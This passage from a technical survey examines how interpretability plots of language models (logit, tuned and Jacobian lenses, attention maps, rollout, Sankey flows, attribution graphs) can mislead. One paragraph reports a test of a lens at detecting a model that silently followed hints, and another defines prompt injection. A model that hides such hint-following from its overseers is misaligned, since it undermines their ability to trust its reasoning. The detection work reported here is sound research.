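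where h is the cell, U is the model's unembedding matrix and norm is its final normalisation. The matrix M and the vector b are fixed for each layer. RMSNorm divides every word's score in a cell by the same positive number, which cannot change their order, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes for one of these lenses. The order depends only on

d(w)·h + c(w)

where d(w) is a direction belonging to word w and c(w) is a constant that comes from b. A word grid is therefore a stack of projection plots, one for each of the 50,000 to 250,000 entries in a typical vocabulary, and each cell shows only the name of the highest.

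When b is zero, lengthening a cell's vector multiplies every score by the same factor, so the growth of vectors with depth does not change the printed word. But the average vector shared by a layer's cells can still make the same few words appear all along a row.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens leaves the cell as it is, with M as the identity matrix and b as zero:

LogitLens(h) = U · norm(h)

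The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It gives the prediction a model would make if the model stopped at a given layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this method ignores everything the later layers would add.

To draw the grid, nostalgebraist ran a passage through a 48-layer GPT-2, applied the formula to the cells and printed each one's top word. Each column belongs to one input token, but its words are guesses about the next token. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", the final guess was a comma, and the correct word was "billion". The lowest rows often held nonsense, and the rows above them held words of the right grammatical type. The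 model's final choice often became the top guess well below the top row.

The grid can miss both the storage and the movement of information. In another example, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say", so the model had to copy "plasma". In the last column, that word became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the earlier "plasma" to copy it, and the word did rank strikingly high in the earlier column. But it was not the top word there, so a grid of top words doesn't show where the copied word came from.

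The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the final layer's coordinates. nostalgebraist points out that a model could instead rotate its vectors at each layer and undo the rotation later, which would turn the grid into nonsense without changing the model's predictions. Residual connections discourage this by making it easy to keep the same coordinates, and weight decay discourages it by favouring many small changes over a few large ones. But concept directions do rotate with depth, so the assumption is only approximately true.

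The logit lens fails badly in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often printed the input token itself in more than half the layers. To measure the lens's bias towards particular words in GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's word probabilities and the model's final probabilities over a large body of text. The KL divergence between the two averages, a measure of how much they differ, was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

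Because of this bias, a change within a column may not reflect relevant processing by the model. If the lens gives a word too much probability in the lower rows of every prompt, the word's probability will fall in higher rows whether or not the model has processed anything relevant to it.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues replaced the identity with a fitted map:

TunedLens(h) = U · norm(A·h + b)

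Each layer has its own A and b. They left the model unchanged and adjusted A and b over 250 training steps to bring the lens's word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and it predicted the next token better in every model family they tested. In a grid for GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable below layer 21, while the tuned lens produced plausible words. They also found that removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens from the model's own computation tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

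However, a map that learns to predict the final output can report what later layers will compute rather than what the cell holds. Suppose a cell contains "France" and a signal that the sentence asks for a capital city, and a later layer will combine them into "Paris". In the training text, cells that contain both regularly come before a final prediction of "Paris", so the map learns to output "Paris" for this cell, although no layer has computed it yet. The plot then shows the answer at too early a layer, and may not show "France" at all.

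Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report this pattern in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer was "red", with "Mars" as the intermediate step. The tuned lens put "red" first from 38% of the way up the network, with "Mars" lower on its list, if it appeared at all.

They also found that without the constant b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same probabilities as the logit lens in roughly the first third of the network. Because b doesn't depend on the prompt, a plausible-looking word in those rows may reflect only which words are common.

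### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that measures effects instead of fitting predictions. It starts from a small change. If the cell at position t and layer l changes by a small vector δ, the final-layer vector at position t′ changes by approximately

K(t, t′) · δ,  with K(t, t′) = ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The matrix K is called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector responds to one coordinate of the cell. Attention can carry the effect to the right, so there is a separate matrix for the cell's own position and for every later one. The lens averages them all:

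J(l) = average of K(t, t′) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

It then applies the model's normal last steps to the result:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(l)·h))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. For each passage, the software runs the model forwards, then does one backward pass for each coordinate of the final vectors. Each backward pass starts from all positions at once, which adds up the effects on every later position. A large model needs thousands of backward passes for each passage, but this computation is done only once. Reading a cell afterwards takes one matrix multiplication.

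If J is the identity, the formula becomes the logit lens. Near the top of the network, few layers remain to change anything, so J approaches the identity and the two lenses agree.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Suppose strengthening the France direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of fifty prompts. In only one of them, which asks for a capital, it also raises the score of "Paris" by 4. In that prompt's Jacobian, the effect on "Paris" is four times the effect on "France". Averaged over all fifty prompts, the effect on "France" is still 1, but the effect on "Paris" is 4/50, or 0.08.

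The separation is only partial, because the derivative still passes through every later layer. If half the passages had called for a capital city, "Paris" would have averaged 2 and beaten "France". Some evidence suggests that averaging helps. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) replaced the average with each prompt's exact Jacobian in three open models, and suggests that details of the individual context added noise and probably hurt the results.

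Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out exactly what survives the averaging. For a direction v of length one,

‖J·v‖ = a(v) · ρ₁(v) · ρ₂(v)

where a(v) is the average size of the effect of moving along v. The factor ρ₁ measures how steady the effect is across later positions, and ρ₂ how similar it is across contexts. Both run from 0 to 1. A direction with an average effect of 10 but a combined consistency of 0.05 scores 0.5, less than a direction with an effect of 2 and a consistency of 0.8. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses it, however much the model depends on it.

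Including later positions also makes a practical difference. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his invited review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At the last word of "Michael Jordan", a model already looks up "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next token may miss this. Versions of the Jacobian lens limited to a cell's own position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

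The Jacobian lens gives each word a separate direction at every layer. In a heatmap for a single word, a cell can therefore be brighter than the cell in the previous row even if the layer between them added nothing.

### Three bands of words

The display used by Gurnee and colleagues has a table of the top word at every layer and position. Below it, a heatmap shows the rank of words the reader selects. Side panels list the top words for one position at all layers, or for one layer at all positions. For the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted to five, but the table also contained "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

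Such tables tend to have three horizontal bands. On the scale Gurnee and colleagues use, which numbers layers by depth from 0 to 100, the words are mostly noise below about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often name abstract concepts that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly" while thinking about citrus fruit. At the token "ook", the middle layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "orange", and the last layers gave "edly", which completes the word.

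The Mars question shows how the bands depend on the lens:

| Part of the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower part of the middle band | fragments such as "vah" | red | color |
| Higher in the middle band | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| Last few layers | red | red | red |

Several statistics support the division. The Jacobian lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in the early layers and jumps in the last few. In the first third of the network, its scores are spread out much like random scores, and in later layers a few words score well above the rest. In the middle band, neighbouring positions share the same top word more often than they do when the positions are shuffled.

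The method itself may contribute to long horizontal streaks, because the lens favours directions whose effects stay steady across later positions, as the factor ρ₁ shows. A streak may therefore not mean that a concept is travelling to the right.

All these statistics come from the lens, so they cannot show whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. The averaged Jacobian has the most room for error in those layers because it has to span the most layers from there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not use a lens. They replaced a country's name in the input with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the cell's vector changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it jumped to one country or the other. Something in the model's processing changes near the boundary, but the test does not show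 whether the early layers hold readable concepts.

The boundaries may also differ between models. When Nanda looked for the bands in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, the blocks were less distinct, and the middle one looked like two or three overlapping bands.

### Finding words that should be there

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model had to compute a known concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They compared how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including questions like the Mars one. The tuned lens did worst overall. As few as ten passages were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives.

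This score counts a success if the right word ranks highly at any layer, with no penalty for wrong words elsewhere. It shows that the lens can find a concept the researcher already expects, but it doesn't measure how often a surprising word in a new grid is correct.

The ranking reverses for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens is best and the Jacobian lens worst through most of the network. A forum post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens isn't designed to predict the next token, which explains much of this apparent failure. It also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which is harder to dismiss, although the logit lens is known to work unusually well on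 GPT-2.

The post's checks are useful for any lens. After its author removed a constant that favoured common tokens, the correct token's median rank at the lowest layer worsened from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens and from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. In another test, the author kept only the largest entries of J, and this version appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top words, all filler such as commas and spaces. Running unrelated prompts through the same lens exposes this kind of false success.

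*Silent Dissent* (2026) builds such a comparison into its score. It counts how often the name of interest appears among a lens's top 100 words and subtracts the rate for an unrelated control name. It also fixes the band of layers in advance.

The top word can be wrong even when the general topic is right. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) examined models working on a task with the moves left, up, right and down. Probes recovered direction information better from cells where the Jacobian lens responded strongly to direction words, but the lens did not reliably rank the correct move first at those positions. So a cell full of direction words is better evidence that the model represents directions there than that it has chosen the top-ranked one.

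### What the vocabulary leaves out

A lens can print only single tokens. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) appears at best as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. The list also has no grammar, so a cell that gives "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has linked the number to the legs. Some cells give words that Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret.

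The tokenizer's vocabulary therefore partly determines what a grid can show. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Nanda and two collaborators found tokens meaning "what does it mean" at the ends of ambiguous lines, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. Nanda calls these results preliminary, but an English vocabulary without such tokens could not have shown the pattern so directly.

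Printing one word per cell also discards much of what the scores contain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object. They took the tuned lens's scores for just two tokens, "yes" and "no", at every layer. Probes given these scores could recover much of the information about the picture, including details the question had not mentioned.

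The lens's directions are also only approximate. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", then approximated each vector with 16 of the lens's word directions. The approximation captured a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, though that small part had a large effect on which concept the model named when asked. But a derivative describes small changes, and the lens applies it to the whole cell, so its direction for "France" may not be the one that later layers use.

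A missing word is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, can steer a model even when the logit lens cannot decode them. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example with the Jacobian lens, using a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top ten words in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, that word appeared at three positions. The next-word prediction depended on a property that the grid did not show.

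### An outside replication

Nanda's review is the most detailed outside check. Nanda and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their vectors were unusually long. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts behind non-English text; typing errors | replicated |
| Word associations | low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
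| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | moderate success |
| Changing which item the model names | weak but positive effect |
| Two-step factual questions | an effect, but swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry and arithmetic | not replicated |

Nanda suggests that experimental error or the weaker model may explain the failures, and is convinced that the lens gives access to intermediate concepts the model uses. The review has more caveats about individual readings. It warns of "many false positives", from errors in the method and from people misinterpreting the words. It describes the lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and calls for more data on how often the lens is wrong.

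A comment under a forum copy of the review contains a small amount of such data. The commenter fixed the analysis in advance, then tested a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour on new examples, while a baseline that only counted words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set for success, and by these figures a reader could have learned almost as much from the text as from the lens. On control examples without hints, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter describes this as chance and as a sign that the lens did not invent hidden behaviour, although the interval lies slightly above 0.5, the usual chance level for such scores. The test covered only one behaviour in one small model.

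## Drawing movement between token positions

Path diagrams use arrows or bands to show links between columns, which a grid of decoded words leaves out. Only attention moves information between columns, so the simplest diagrams draw a head's attention weights. More refined ones also account for the vectors that the weights multiply.

### Attention maps and the dispute over them

An attention head computes a query vector qᵢ for each destination position and a key vector kⱼ for each source position. In the standard design, the attention weight is

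αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ·kⱼ / √m)

where m is the number of coordinates in a query. An attention map colours one square for each pair of positions, or joins two words with a line whose thickness is the weight. The weights for each destination add up to one, so the map shows a pattern even if the head copies almost nothing.

In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether such a map explains a model's prediction. Both mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a vector for each position. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a classifier makes its prediction from the average.

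*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The agreement was modest. The average rank correlation with the first measure was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

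Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", but a different set of weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a map should not be used to identify the words responsible for a prediction, since very different maps can give the same output.

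Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered maps. The network computes its weights with a component trained alongside the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same answer.

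Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention by training versions of the network that weighted every word equally. On one news dataset, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the attention there could not reveal much. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In their most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave a recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete network to make predictions similar to the original network's with different attention. Its maps differed less from the originals than those of Jain and Wallace, and its weights lowered the simpler network's score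 on film reviews to 0.700, but on records labelled for anaemia its weights worked as well as the original ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training method on question answering and inference tasks, where the method failed to produce different attention.

The two sets of results are compatible. The simpler network's scores show that trained attention tends to pick out informative words, but not that the original network's prediction depends on those particular weights. The altered maps show that in many cases it does not.

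### Attention rollout

Jain and Wallace also replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, and the correlation on film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. A recurrent network's vector for "waste" already contains information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on that position need not mean that the word itself mattered. Transformers have the same problem above the first layer, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information across positions.

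Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input tokens. If W(l) is the matrix of layer l's attention weights, averaged over heads, rollout computes

A(l) = ½W(l) + ½I,  R(l) = A(l) · R(l−1)

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, and R(0) = I. The entry of R(l) for positions i and j adds up all paths from input token j to the cell at position i, multiplying the weights along each path.

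They tested it on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each sentence, they replaced one token at a time with a blank and measured the change in the prediction. In the top layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout had no such advantage on DistilBERT, a small pretrained model that they tested on sentiment. For that model, they used a gradient-based measure of importance, and its correlations with both raw attention and rollout were between 0.08 and 0.14.

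Rollout makes strong assumptions. It weights attention and the residual connection equally at every layer, and it ignores the MLPs and the content that each head copies. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for the propagation that the rollout matrix describes, not for how the model's vectors actually change.

In language models that read from left to right, rollout also favours early tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens and every head divides its attention equally among the positions available to it. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 94% of the last cell to the first token, 5% to the second and 1% to the third. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Attention sinks make the bias worse. Abnar and Zuidema, whose models had no causal mask, recommend correcting for the number of positions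 each token can attend to before applying rollout to models that have one.

### Weighting attention by what it carries

An attention weight leaves out W, the matrix that determines which part of a source vector the head copies. A better measure of the amount copied is the length of the vector that arrives:

size(i, j) = ‖αᵢⱼ · hⱼ · W‖

Here hⱼ·W is the value vector, which is what the head would add to the destination if it gave position j its full attention.

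In a made-up example, the three tokens are "The Paris metro" and a head writes to "metro". The first coordinate represents France and the second represents everything else. Before the head writes, the cell at "metro" is (1, 2). The last column of the table gives a measure explained below.

| Source | Attention weight | Value vector | Vector added | Length added | Route importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
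| The | 0.70 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.14) | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.20 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| metro, through the head | 0.10 | (−4, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| metro, through the residual connection | – | – | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.72 |

"The" receives the most raw attention, followed by "Paris" and "metro". But "Paris" adds the longest vector and "The" the shortest. In a diagram of raw weights, the thickest arrow would start at the token that contributes least. This happens when a head uses the first token as an attention sink.

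However, a contribution's length doesn't show its direction. The head's contribution from "metro" removes some of the France coordinate that "Paris" adds, but both lengths are positive.

### Routes traced back from the output

Ferrando and Voita take direction into account when they choose which edges to keep. Each vector z that enters a cell, including the one from the residual connection, gets a high score if it lies close to their sum y:

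proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. In the example, y is (1.6, 2.14), so ‖y‖₁ is 3.74. The vector from "Paris" differs from y by 2.74, so its proximity is 1. Dividing that by the total of 4.14 gives 0.24.

The algorithm works backwards from the prediction, using these scores to determine which edges to keep. At a threshold of 0.04, which Ferrando and Voita use in an example with GPT-2 small, it keeps the edge from "Paris" and removes the one from "The".

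The method can miss heads that remove content. The head's contribution from "metro" points against the sum, so its proximity is negative and the formula sets it to zero. Janiak and colleagues found heads that erase an earlier head's output, and these would probably get low scores for the same reason.

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with heads that other researchers had found by activation patching, which replaces activations and measures the change in output. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes contained mostly the known heads, but also several that appeared for nearly every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. A diagram of a single prompt therefore mixes the mechanism for the task with processing that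 the model does regardless of the task.

The main advantage is speed. Finding the routes for a batch of 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. But each importance score compares a vector with the next cell, not with the final prediction. So an edge can supply most of a cell's content and still not affect the predicted word, if later layers use a different part of that cell.

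### A Sankey diagram that is always full

A Sankey diagram draws flows as bands whose widths represent amounts. In the tool described by Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, bands run from the input tokens up through the layers to the predicted word. The tool computes their widths from the top down. At each position i, attention receives the share

sᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖hᵢ‖)

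where aᵢ is the attention output and hᵢ is the cell before the layer. The tool divides this share among the source positions in proportion to μᵢⱼ, the attention weight averaged over heads. The rest follows the residual connection straight down. If F(l, i) is the flow at position i after layer l, the flow one layer lower is

F(l−1, j) = Σ (over i ≥ j) μᵢⱼ · sᵢ · F(l, i) + (1 − sⱼ) · F(l, j)

The MLP gets a band too, but its flow leaves the column and rejoins it within the same layer.

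These equations conserve the total flow whatever the model does. For each destination i, the weights μᵢⱼ sum to one over all source positions j, so when the flow is added up over j, the first term becomes the sum of sᵢ·F(l, i) and the second becomes the sum of (1 − sⱼ)·F(l, j). Together they equal the total flow at layer l. If 100 units leave the top, 100 units arrive at the bottom, even in a network with random weights. An unbroken set of bands from input to output is therefore not evidence that information travelled between them. The tool can also hide all but the largest attention bands, so the visible widths may not add up even though the underlying ones do.

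Only the relative widths can carry information about the model, and they share the weaknesses of the quantities used to compute them. In "The Paris metro", the attention output is (0.6, 0.14), so attention gets 21.6 of every 100 units at "metro". The diagram divides this flow by raw attention, so it sends 15.1 units to "The" and only 4.3 to "Paris". The share sᵢ also ignores direction. If attention cancelled 90% of a cell's vector, attention would receive 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the flow, and the diagram would draw a wide band where content was being removed.

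Brunello and colleagues use the diagram to investigate an error by Mistral 7B. Asked to reverse 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the point where the model wrote 3, the decoded output of an MLP near layer 29 contained the correct digit, 8. That MLP's band carried 1.7% of the flow, while the other bands in the layer each carried at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to pass it on. The decoded digit gives this idea some support, but the difference of 0.1 percentage points gives it almost none without a comparison with digits the model got right.

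### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs replace whole cells with smaller units called features, each ideally responding to one recognisable concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) obtain these features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any token.

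Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two changes. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from the original run, and they add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. After these changes, the input to each feature t is a plain sum over earlier features, tokens and error terms:

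input(t) = Σₛ a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of source s, and w(s→t) combines all the routes from s to t through attention heads and residual connections. Each term in the sum is an edge of the graph.

The corrected replacement always gives exactly the original output, because the error term makes up any difference. If a real MLP output is 10 and the transcoder produces 6, the error term is 4. If the transcoder produces 0, the error term is 10, and the final output still matches. *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws similar graphs for an image generator, therefore treats faithfulness to the original model as a separate question from whether the sums are consistent, and tests faithfulness by removing features from the original model.

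Error terms also have no incoming edges, so routes traced back from the output end when they reach one. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to input tokens, and the other 39% began at error terms. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found that editing one fact in a model lowered this traceable share by a median of about 0.3, but lowered a more lenient score that gives partial credit by only about 0.06. A transcoder trained on the original model can thus still produce a graph after the computation has changed, with error terms accounting for much of what the transcoder misses.

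An edge means only that, for this prompt and with attention held fixed, feature s adds a certain amount to the input of feature t in the replacement model. Testing whether the original model does the same requires an experiment. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Single edges and short chains are therefore better supported than long paths. In their case studies, they usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful result more likely.

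*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that the graph explains the substitute model first, and that interventions on the original model provide a partly independent check. A wrong graph would tend to predict effects that do not appear.

### Missing steps and unstable edges

A replacement model can reproduce every output and still omit a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this in a network built by hand to compute

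(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. According to the team's forum post, the transcoder had learned a lookup table in the first layer and wrote the final answer directly from there. A graph of this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two. A transcoder trained to imitate each layer separately kept both steps.

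The training objective encourages such shortcuts. It penalises active features, but adds little penalty when an already active feature writes to more layers. Graphs of Google's Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this. In cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers, whereas in graphs from separate transcoders they were spread across the network. The real model's mechanism is unknown, so the post acknowledges that the cross-layer version might be right in a particular case.

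Choosing which edges to display adds another uncertainty. A full graph can have millions of edges, and researchers remove the weaker ones. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same graphs from Gemma 2 2B with nine combinations of thresholds. On average, two versions of a graph shared only a third of their combined edges. The edges present in all nine versions still carried about 81% of the total edge weight, so the versions differed mostly in their weak edges.

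Parekh also tested whether such stable edges affect the model's output. For the features these edges connect, Parekh copied in activity from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output by 57% of the maximum achieved with all the features in any version, compared with 20% for the same number of random features. The result supports the choice of features, but it does not test the individual edges between them.

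Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind reproduced many of the original findings on smaller open models. Their report, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes attribution graphs as traces of one run rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs split this structure into separate features for particular combinations of inputs. In many graphs, error terms completely blocked the important paths.

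### Why a head attends where it does

An attribution graph that holds attention fixed does not show why information moves from one token position to another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show why the attention heads attended to that word.

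Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting the attention score, the quantity that enters the softmax, into contributions from pairs of features:

qᵢ·kⱼ ∝ Σ a(f) · a(g) · (v(f)ᵀ · M · v(g)) + remaining terms

Feature f is active at the destination and g at the source, v(f) and v(g) are their directions, and M is a matrix fixed by training. For the "Sally" prompt, the important heads responded both to names in general and to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only where these heads computed their attention. The model then stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The method explains the score for one pair of positions, but not necessarily the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores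 of all the competing positions.

A label such as "the head that finds names" may not hold on other prompts, even when the head's role in one prompt is well explained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects a head's strongest attention patterns from a large body of varied text. The paper reports that a head's behaviour on such text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, based on a recurring pattern in its case studies and earlier research rather than a measured rate.

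One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On varied text, it also linked the two parts of long words that the tokenizer had split, and linked the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention maps nor the feature analysis had revealed.

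Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, although Luger and colleagues checked only a handful of cases. Readers can make similar checks on many open models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages on the website Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

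A third head shows how the word at the end of an arrow can mislead. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, this head gave 0.87 of its attention at "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia into the cell at "a". An attention map of the later head would draw a thick line between two unrelated words.

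The later head appears to link places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original passage lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, so the mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the original attention.

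## How scale, colour, smoothing and selection can create a pattern

After computing a number for every cell, a researcher chooses which version of the number to plot, how to colour it, which prompts to average and which examples to show. Any of these choices can create a step, a diagonal or a curve in the plot, even when the underlying numbers are correct.

### A steady rise that looks like a step

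Many word grids colour a cell by the probability that a lens gives to a word. Probability changes little near 0% and 100%, so the same change in a word's score can look large or invisible. Log-odds do not flatten out in this way. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* switched to them because several image crops had probabilities close to 100%, and *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives them from the softmax. If z(w) is the score of word w,

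ln(p / (1 − p)) = z(w) − ln Σ (over v ≠ w) exp z(v)

Suppose a lens chooses between only two words, and the log-odds of one of them climb by 1 per layer from −5 to +5:

| Layer | Log-odds | Probability | Rank | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | tied | 1.00 |
| 7 | +2 | 88% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | +5 | 99.3% | 1 | 0.06 |

Every layer adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability rises from 12% to 88% within the middle four of the ten layers. It changes by only 11 percentage points over the first three layers and another 11 over the last three. A heatmap of the probability therefore makes the computation look concentrated between layers 3 and 7. Plotting the log-odds instead turns the step into a straight line. If a step remains in the log-odds plot, the softmax did not create it.

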